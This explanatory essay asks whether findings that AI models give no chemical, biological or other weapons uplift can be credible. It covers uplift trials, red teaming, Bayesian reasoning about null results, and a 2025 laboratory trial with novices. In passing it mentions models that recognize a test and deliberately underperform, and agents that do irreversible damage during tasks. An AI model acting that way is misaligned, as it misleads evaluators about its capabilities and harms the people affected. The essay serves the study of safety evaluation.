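# Can a finding that an AI model gives no weapons uplift be credible?

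## What does a finding of no weapons uplift claim?

Developers of large AI models, and some governments, test the models to find out whether they could help someone make a weapon. Most of this testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and some concerns cyberattacks. The testers look for uplift, which is how much better a person or group can make or use a weapon with an AI model than without it. A negative finding is a report that tests found no uplift, or none above a stated threshold. Developers use such findings when they decide whether to release a model. A government might one day use one to show other governments that it is keeping to an international ban on AI weapons assistance.

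### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is a comparison, so the statement that a model "gives no uplift" is incomplete on its own. A full statement specifies the user, the task, the baseline (what the user would have had instead of the model) and the threshold (how large a gain has to be before it counts).

Whether a navigation app helps drivers depends on the driver, the task, the baseline and how large a gain counts as help. A visitor to an unfamiliar city might need 50 minutes to reach the railway station using only road signs and 30 minutes using the app. If a gain of ten minutes counts as help, the app helps. A taxi driver with twenty years in the city may gain a minute or nothing. If the visitor's task is instead to find a free parking space at the station, the app may be useless. If the baseline is last year's version of the app rather than road signs, the visitor's gain shrinks to perhaps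 two minutes, although the new app is exactly as good as it was. And if the threshold is half an hour, the original gain of twenty minutes no longer counts as help. All of these answers are correct, so someone who wanted to report that the app doesn't help drivers could do so with accurate measurements by choosing the right conditions.

Weapons tests have the same structure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies each part for a large study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The users had a little technical schooling. Those in the biology part, for example, had passed at least one college course in a relevant life science but had not completed a degree in the field. Their task was to write a plan for an attack that would cause at least 100 casualties, and experts graded the plans without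 knowing which group each came from. The baseline was the internet with an ordinary search engine. To meet the threshold, a gain had to be both statistically significant and meaningfully large. The study measured help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing plan, since a model may be good for only one of these. Nobody in the study made anything, so the results apply only to planning.

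The baseline deserves particular suspicion because it can change over time. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies, and shifting baselines were among the difficulties that came up. If the comparison group may use last year's model, the measured uplift excludes whatever that model already contributed. A developer could release five models in a row, each adding too little over its predecessor to count, and the fifth could still be much more useful to a weapon maker than the internet was before the first release.

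### Four claims under one phrase

Even with all the terms filled in, "no uplift" can stand for any of four claims, and people often run them together:

- The model lacks the knowledge.
- The model has the knowledge, but people gain nothing from it.
- People gain something, but less than the threshold.
- The testers found nothing.

The claim that a model lacks specialist knowledge of weapons is about the model alone. If true, it rules out much of the possible uplift, though perhaps not all of it, because the model might still translate a foreign paper for someone or keep a long project organized.

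A finding that people gain nothing from a knowledgeable model is also a claim about those people. It can be true because the internet already supplied the same facts, because users don't know what to ask, or because the hard part of the work is manual skill. Gupta and colleagues saw a gap of this sort between a model's knowledge and what users gain from it. Model-assisted plans were sometimes rated equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A finding like this can go out of date without any change to the model, for instance if users get better at asking questions.

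Saying that people gain less than the threshold concedes that the model gives them some help, but puts a limit on how much. A reader who does not know the threshold learns almost nothing from the claim.

The last of the four claims, that the testers found nothing, describes a search. It is the only one the testers can observe directly; they have to infer the others. It is also the easiest to make true, because it holds whether the failed search was long and expensive or took an afternoon.

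The finding is also ambiguous about which model it covers. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, and testing the model with these safeguards measures something different from testing it without them. Gupta and colleagues tested before release and caution that their results do not describe how the deployed model behaves. A finding of no uplift from a model with safeguards may not apply when someone can remove them, as a government with control over the developer presumably could.

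### Is there a ban to comply with?

As of December 2026 no international ban on AI weapons assistance is in force. It is still a proposal.

The nearest existing law is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, which covers AI by implication. Article III forbids states to assist, encourage or induce anyone to acquire biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's paper *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the Convention applies to the purpose for which someone uses a technology, not to the technology itself, and so covers weapons work done with the help of a language model. On that reading, a state that used a model to help a weapons program would already be in breach. But the Convention doesn't limit what a model may be able to do or require anyone to test one, and it has no inspectorate to which a state could submit the results.

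Proposals for international agreements go further. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and more than 300 prominent figures have backed, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. One possible red line it lists is a ban on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states check whether others were keeping their commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on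 frontier AI* (2026).

Governments have not addressed this in a treaty. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The agreements between the United States and China do not address it directly. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported a mechanism for handling AI-related incidents, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) concerns human involvement in military decisions. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*,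 James Lewis (2026) of the Center for European Policy Analysis finds little interest in formal agreements anywhere and thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with Washington.

If states did agree on a ban, its wording would determine which of the four claims a government had to establish. The two proposals above differ more than they seem to, because Amodei's covers conduct and the red-lines example covers the system itself. Amodei's rule would forbid anyone to use AI to build a biological weapon. Testing a model cannot show compliance with that rule, because a state could have a powerful model without misusing it, or misuse a weak one. A rule like the red-lines example would forbid uplift itself, so a finding of no uplift would be the natural evidence of compliance.

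Read strictly, the red-lines rule would require that nobody gain anything from the model. No capable general-purpose model could meet that standard, since it would at least save a trained chemist some reading. A workable ban would instead need the claim that the gain stays below an agreed threshold for every kind of user the ban covers, even when the model is used as well as anyone could use it. Evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge would nearly establish this claim, but developers of the leading models are in a poor position to offer it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI put the biological misuse risk of their own 2025 models between medium and high. A testing team can claim only that it searched and found nothing, so it also needs an argument about how good the search was to support a claim about the threshold.

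### How testers look for uplift

The cheapest way to look for uplift is a question benchmark, in which testers give the model a fixed set of questions, often multiple choice, and mark its answers. The score is evidence of whether the model has the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't measure what people can do with the model's help. Paskov and colleagues point out that such benchmarks tend to leave out users and their surroundings, and that scores alone are a poor guide to real-world effects. A high score doesn't show that anyone would gain from using the model, but a very low score would still be useful to a skeptic if the questions covered the right topics.

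A red team is a group that tries to make a system do something wrong. In weapons testing, its members are often specialists who press the model for dangerous help over many exchanges. One success shows that somebody can get such help from the model. Failing to get it shows much less, and neither outcome shows how much further an ordinary user would get with the model than with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues therefore value red teaming as a way to discover failures but do not accept it, by itself, as a basis for deciding whether a model gives systematic uplift to a population.

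In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group of people the model and another only the baseline, usually assigning people at random. Both groups do the same task, and the researchers compare the results. Only this design measures the comparison in the definition, so it is the only one that bears directly on whether people gain nothing or too little to count. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 such trials with their interviewees, including six on biology. The trials ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues call the name "human uplift trial" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement in performance. A trial measures only particular people using a particular model over a limited number of hours or weeks.

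All of these tests depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training to bring out a model's full ability. If elicitation is weak, a capable model can appear harmless.

### Who makes negative findings, and why a state might

Developers are the obvious testers because they have the model first. Amodei told the Security Council, in the speech that Stanciuc covered, that Anthropic tests each of its models for hazardous abilities, including biological and cyber ones, and publishes the resulting risk reports. Governments have also set up testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside groups such as RAND, SecureBio and Active Site work on the biological side, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) lists many more organizations that do or fund such research.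 Paskov and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. However, three of the 16 trials in those interviews were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

No state has yet had to defend its models before a treaty body. If one did, it would probably bear the burden of proof. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of meetings of AI scientists, already places that burden on developers. It holds that they should demonstrate that their systems will not cross a red line, and it lists rigorous empirical evaluation as one way to do so. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports a speech in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for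 something similar between states, calling for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, with independent oversight.

The alternatives to a test report are also unattractive. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but that approach has always been hard to apply to biology because the same equipment serves peaceful and hostile ends. Lewis recalls that even restrictions on breweries were considered in early efforts at control. A general-purpose model is harder still to classify, since the same copy could tutor a medical student and advise a weapon maker. A rule about possession would catch everyone, which leaves a rule about effects. A negative finding is evidence about effects that a government can publish without giving foreigners access to the model.

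That convenience is also a problem, because the government that offers the finding may have chosen the user, the task, the baseline and the threshold, and it may control the model and employ the testers. Lewis remembers that in conventional arms talks, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and left out Chinese ones. Any government could set an uplift threshold in its own favor in the same way, and this would be harder to spot, because far fewer people can judge a grading scheme for laboratory tasks than can tell which tanks a treaty covers. The most important reader is therefore an official in a rival government who has not seen the model, cannot repeat the test, and knows which answer the other side wanted. Under what conditions should that skeptical official believe a finding of no uplift?

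## How much should a failed search for uplift change anyone's mind?

A failed search can be good evidence that something is absent if the search would probably have found it. A skeptical official can answer any negative finding by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but taken literally that would make every failed search worthless, and nobody reasons that way. Someone who looks for lost keys on a bookshelf and sees only books concludes that the keys are not there. Astronomers once suspected that a planet called Vulcan was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and decided that it did not exist because they kept looking and never found it. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) uses both cases to show that people often treat an absence of evidence as a good reason to believe in an absence. The inference works for the keys because they would be easy to see on a shelf,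 and it would fail if the person had only glanced at the shelf in the dark.

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the saying using the example of missing fossils. Failing to find a fossil of an intermediate form between two species is evidence that the form never existed, but usually very weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils and paleontologists find only some of those.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a medical trial "negative" when it only failed to find a statistically significant difference between treatments. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference between the treatments if one existed. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the two were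 equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more useful answer than the saying does. A failed search counts for more the likelier it was to succeed had there been something to find. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that there is uplift divided by the probability that there is none:

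*odds of uplift after a null result = odds before × (chance of a null if there is uplift ÷ chance of a null if there is none)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the null result should not change anyone's mind. The closer it is to zero, the more reassuring the null result should be.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives uplift above some agreed threshold. The test has a false alarm rate of 5%, so it indicates uplift in 5% of cases where there is none. Its statistical power, the chance that it detects real uplift, is 36%. These numbers, and those calculated from them below, are illustrative.

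Of 1,000 hypothetical models in this position, 300 give uplift and 700 don't. The test detects uplift in 108 of the 300 and misses it in 192. It raises a false alarm on 35 of the 700 and returns a null on the other 665. That makes 857 nulls, and 192 of them, or about 22%, come from models that do give uplift. A null should therefore lower the official's estimate from 30% to about 22%. With 90% power, the test would miss only 30 of the 300, and a null would lower the estimate to about 4%.

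Both nulls are evidence of absence, so the saying is false as a general rule. In any test worth running, a positive result would raise the official's estimate, so a null must lower it, but the two changes can differ greatly in size. A positive result from the 36% test would raise the estimate from 30% to about 76%, while a null would lower it by only eight points. In the trial that Altman and Bland criticize, the chance of detecting a real difference was no better than the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and a result of "not significant" alone should not have changed anyone's estimate.

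The starting figure matters too. An official who began at 60% would still be at about 14% after a null result from the 90% test. Rival governments will rarely agree on a starting figure, but they can argue about the likelihood ratio separately, because it depends on the test.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) sets a standard that needs no starting probability. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test was very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. Severity measures how thoroughly someone has probed a claim, which is different from how probable the claim is. If a tester spends an afternoon asking a model a few obvious questions and gets no dangerous answers, the result agrees with the claim of no uplift, but the test was not very likely to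 reveal uplift if it existed.

Severity also shows which claim a null result supports. According to *The Error Statistical Philosophy* (2021), failing to refute a hypothesis rarely justifies accepting it, but does rule out particular errors that the test would probably have exposed. A trial might rule out that a model triples people's success rate, but not that it raises the rate by a fifth. The worked example left out this distinction because it treated uplift as all or nothing. A test with 90% power has that power against an effect of a stated size, and less against smaller effects.

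Mayo also warns that a hypothesis can look well supported only because it was compared with one that is easy to refute. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the hypothesis that 90% are white looks infinitely better by comparison. But that swan barely helps to tell whether the share is 90% or 30%. A government could likewise compare "no uplift" with "the model turns anybody into a weapon maker", refute the second, and present the first as well supported.

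The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* admits to having confused severity with power, which is easy to do. A trial's power is set before it starts, but severity also depends on the result. Imagine two trials of equal power that both fall short of significance. In one, the people with the model did slightly worse than the people with the internet. In the other, they did much better and narrowly missed the cutoff. The first is clearly better evidence against a large uplift, but the two would look the same in a report that gave only "no significant difference".

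Mayo objects to Bayesian tests mainly because the likelihood ratio depends only on the data in hand, and not on how the tester obtained or selected them. An official can meet much of this objection by asking how likely the *report* was instead of how likely the data were. Suppose a tester runs three independent versions of the 90% test, perhaps with different tasks or users, and publishes any version that comes out null. If the model does give uplift, the chance of at least one null to publish is 27%, up from 10% for a single test. The official's estimate should then fall only to about 10%, even though every number in the published report is accurate.

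### When the tester might report a null whatever happened

Some testers would report a null result regardless of what they saw. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that this tester would, whether or not the model gives uplift. Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example, 300 give uplift, and 90 of those now get an automatic null. The 90% test misses uplift in 21 of the other 210, for a total of 111 nulls. Models without uplift receive about 676 nulls. An official who reads "no uplift found" should therefore put the probability of uplift at about 14%, compared with 4% if the tester were known to be honest.

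Improving the test hardly helps. Even if it never missed real uplift, the 90 automatic nulls would remain, and the official's estimate would fall no lower than about 12%. The table gives that estimate after a reported null, assuming a 30% starting estimate and a 5% false alarm rate throughout.

| Power of the test | Tester certainly honest | 10% chance of an automatic null | 30% chance | 50% chance |
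|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% | 23% | 25% | 26% |
| 90% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

Doubt about the tester's honesty sets a floor, shown in the bottom row, that better testing cannot get below. With a trusted tester, raising power from 36% to 90% lowers the probability of uplift after a null result by 18 points. With a tester who might be reporting nulls automatically half the time, the same improvement lowers it by about seven. A government in that position would do more for its credibility by giving outsiders reasons to trust the report than by running a larger trial. The floor is higher if the tester is more likely to hide bad results than to invent good ones, because automatic nulls are then more common when there is uplift to hide.

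Whether 12% is tolerable depends on the stakes. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the standard of evidence from how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, the odds of danger must be no higher than 1 to 100 before release makes sense. By that rule, an official facing the 30% tester could never accept a null result if a missed danger were more than about seven and a half times as bad as a false alarm. One honest 90% test would also fail the 100-to-1 standard, but two independent ones would meet it, leaving about a half-percent chance of danger.

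The floor also arises without anyone lying if a broken grading procedure marks every answer harmless, or if a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms. Kaur treats such underperformance as a reason to give a null result less weight than the formula implies.

### What repetition adds

If one weak test lowers the estimate only from 30% to 22%, running more can lower it further. This works when the tests are independent, meaning that if the model does give uplift, a miss by one test doesn't make the next more likely to miss it. A second null result from an independent test with 36% power lowers the estimate to 16%, and a third lowers it to about 12%.

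Repeating a test helps most when a single run can miss the problem by chance. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports experiments on AI agents that sometimes do irreversible damage while carrying out a task. The most capable model in the study did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so an auditor who watched a single run of that task would have had an 84% chance of seeing no damage. If the runs are independent, watching 18 of them would bring that chance below 5%.

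Combining weak tests also means including the few that found an effect. Altman and Bland recall 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, and doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment. When researchers combined all the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Someone who only counted how many trials reached significance would have seen 19 that didn't and five that did, and wrongly concluded that the drugs don't work.

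Further tests add less evidence if they share a blind spot with the first. Three teams might all prompt the model in the same clumsy way, or all recruit students who don't know what to ask. If the second and third teams are bound to miss whatever the first missed, and to agree with it on everything else, their null results are certain once the first team finds nothing, so the estimate stays at 22%.

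The same problem can arise inside a single test. Red teamers often write many prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts in each family of variations and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, a set of prompts provides only about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would, so 520 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. A hundred trials would require a hundred fresh starts, with nothing carried over between them and a different operator or random starting point for each.

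More null results can even make a claim less believable. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modeled police lineups in which each witness identifies a guilty suspect about half the time. Witnesses this unreliable should sometimes disagree, so a long run of identical answers suggests that the lineup was biased toward one person. If one lineup in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

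The tester who may be reporting automatically produces the same pattern. An honest team running a test with a 5% false alarm rate should get a false alarm about once in 20 tries, so it would have trouble matching the perfect record that an automatic reporter would produce. After this tester reports two nulls from the 90% test, the official's estimate is about 12%. After 20 nulls in a row it has climbed back to 19%, and after 50 it is 27%, nearly where it began.

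Getting the second null from somebody else is usually better. If two testers each have an independent 30% chance of reporting a null whatever they find, two nulls from 90% tests bring the estimate to about 6%. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that a second source is not always better. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives its answer at random. If a random answer would seldom be favorable, two favorable answers from one instrument are good evidence that it is reliable, and this can outweigh the benefit of using a second instrument. But a tester who would report a null whatever happened gives the favorable answer nearly every time, and under their formula two sources are then better than one. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, reached a similar result by treating unreliable sources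 as biased instead of random, which is closer to the situation of governments reporting on their own models.

Doubt about a source also weakens one strong result more than it weakens several modest ones. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) includes a simple model in which a witness reports what he saw unless a die lands on six, in which case he lies. That one-in-six chance of a lie cuts the weight of his testimony by about half. It would weaken a very strong piece of evidence far more, because evidence can't be more trustworthy than the person reporting it. Ten weaker items from ten separate sources lose little, and together they can still add up to strong evidence.

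### Can a test ever show that a capability is absent?

Some researchers would not accept a failed search as evidence that a model gives no uplift. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with better prompts, further training or better software around it, and no method exists for telling when testers have reached the limit. Barnett and Thiergart point to a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and a different way of working, it exploited 71% on the first try and all of them when allowed several attempts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global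 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the milder claim that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

This is a serious objection to reports that say a model "cannot" do something. It is weaker against the claim a government would need to make under a ban, that uplift stays below a threshold for certain users. Medicine routinely accepts claims of that form. Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, notes that when many trials find no detectable difference, reviewers conclude that a treatment "does not work". They mean that any effect is trivially small and further studies are unnecessary.

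Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the railways do something similar with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* applies the method to cyberattacks. It divides the total risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and concentrates on the easiest, because a model that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. It then uses test tasks to represent each scenario and explains why the tests are good enough. The institute doesn't expect the argument to work indefinitely. Confidence in it should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold, which is awkward for developers who already rate their own models' biological risk between medium and high.

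Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. In that case, testers only need to find what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could do. Testers might manage this if they are more skilled than the attackers or have advantages the attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle against amateurs, much harder against a state, and not something current tests achieve. But this dispute is about how large the chance of detection is, which is a term in the Bayesian formula.

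Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) make the same connection in a formal model of dangerous-capability testing, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. Their estimate of an AI model's danger is the highest level that testers have seen, which is always a lower bound. They give each level of danger a test sensitivity, the rate at which the tests pick up danger at that level. If the AI model's true level is above a threshold, the chance that testers see nothing above that threshold is *e*<sup>−S</sup>, where S is the sensitivity added up between the threshold and the true level. Testers miss the danger 37% of the time if S is 1, and 5% of the time if S is 3. So a lower bound can support a claim about what lies above it, provided somebody knows the sensitivity. Kaur would measure the corresponding figure with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability, and finds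 that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the detection rate.

A bounded claim should state its bound as a number. If testers see no harmful output in 520 independent prompts, Kaur can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is useful for ruling out common harmful answers, but of little use if one answer in 10,000 would be enough for a catastrophe. It also covers only prompts like those in the test. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recast "the model can't do this" as the claim that its success rate is below a stated threshold. They applied this idea to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

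Some AI researchers already report null results this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how models acquire bad behavior, set a threshold before the run for how small an effect had to be to count as negligible. It claimed a "bounded absence" only when the whole range of plausible values for the effect fell within that threshold. Otherwise, it called the absence unbounded. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which deals with content moderation on online platforms, proposes three verdicts for similar reasons: a finding, no finding, and uninformative. The evaluator must fix the boundary between the last two before extracting any data, because afterwards it would be tempting to report "no finding" from a test that could not have found anything.

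## What did the largest laboratory trial find, and why did it find so little?

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. About half of them could use the leading AI models of the time, and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people with models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. The paper describes the study as the largest and longest randomized trial of AI help for novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory.

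### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates. About half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attempted five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later exercise in measuring RNA. For safety, the team used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically separate.

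Each task specified only an objective. Participants had to find a method, work out how the equipment functioned and choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff taught only safety, but participants could try each task as often as they liked.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, journals and textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same sources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

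The team took several precautions that would matter to an official who suspects that a tester would report a null result whatever happened. It publicly registered its main outcome measure before the participants started. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check the draw. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know who had made them.

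After the trial ended, the team cut the quantity of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original amount. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. Changes like these can create or hide an effect, but the team made both before it learned which results belonged to which group, and Hong and colleagues disclose them.

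The trial's funding could also raise suspicion. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, and it had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Public registration gives some protection here too, because outsiders can tell if a registered trial is never published.

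### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The table gives this result and several others as risk ratios, meaning the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them. The range in brackets is the 95% interval, roughly the values that are plausible given the data.

| Measure | Planned in advance? | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
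|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Yes, main outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | Yes, secondary | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | Yes, secondary | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | Yes, secondary | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | Yes, secondary | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| A typical task, pooling all five | No | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

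The main outcome is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. There were only nine successes in total, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, the same as the weaker test in the worked example above.

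Because so few people finished, the team added an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model and accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that access to AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence alone, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas the raw count gave 0.79. The two differ because the model also uses data from tasks that more people completed. Three alternative versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but their results for individual tasks differed.

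A headline could therefore report either "no uplift" or "uplift of 40%". The first result takes priority because its outcome was registered in advance. But registration also committed the team to an outcome that hardly anyone reached, so this result is one of the least informative in the study, even though it is the most trustworthy.

The other signs of benefit are suggestive. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, though the team had planned this measure as exploratory. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session or finished early, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But the team did not correct for testing several tasks, and four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm up to 19% of the time. When the team divided the last four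 tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be, because participants had to pass each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry through.

This evidence supports a claim that uplift was below a certain size better than it supports "no uplift". If a ban set its threshold at a tripling of novices' success on such tasks, the trial would be fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 stayed below it. The trial could not settle whether they stayed below a threshold of a 50% increase, and the pooled estimate is close to that figure.

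### What the trial left out

Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is. Hong and colleagues caution against concluding that these novices could run a whole project. They are also wary of the results for individual tasks, because participants chose what to work on and some tasks opened only after others. A difference on one task may therefore partly reflect how people spent their time.

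They also say that the results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which matters more for a ban. The trial measured what ordinary participants got out of the models, and many used them clumsily. It did not test specialized biology models, or ordinary models with additional software built around them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, describes further limits in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. He says the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice learning to do laboratory work, and did not address AI help for teams of experts. He also notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.

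The team chose the models for their scores on question sets about laboratory protocols, virology and cloning, and by then some models were beating experts on such questions. Why did this ability help so little in the laboratory?

The novices may have lacked manual skill, which text could not give them, or the models may have done worse in the lab than on the question sets. Hong and colleagues had evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. In the chat transcripts, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task.

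### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the transcripts and the participants' laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), concentrates on the cloning task because its first step needs no manual skill. Participants had to decide which pieces of DNA from a supplied set would fit together, and by what method. This can be done entirely on a computer, so a model should be able to help.

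In the original coding, the computational step looked easy. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 then completed the task. On these figures, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials but failed had got past the computational step, so their trouble seemed to be with the lab work.

The coding had counted people as correct if the right pieces were anywhere in their order, and many had also ordered several wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues looked up what each person actually used in the last attempt. Of these people, 27 had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, about double the 21% that the original coding implied. By this count, 31 of the 48 failures involved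 a plan that could not have worked, however skilled the person was.

The original figure correctly counted people who had requested the right materials, and it became misleading only when readers took it as a count of people who knew how to use those materials. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports, because a sound measurement can still be a poor proxy for what evaluators want to know.

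The reanalysis matters because how long the null result will hold depends on which explanation is right. If manual skill is the barrier, a better model should not change the result much, but if the models gave bad advice, the result holds only until developers fix them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

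Other research on AI suggests that such findings age quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired (at most a fifth of the original effect remained), and another 34% had weakened. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability that newer models no longer show. Queen and Zou tested models rather than people using them, so their rate may not carry over to human trials, but the finding that the model gave wrong advice about DNA is clearly the kind that tends to expire.

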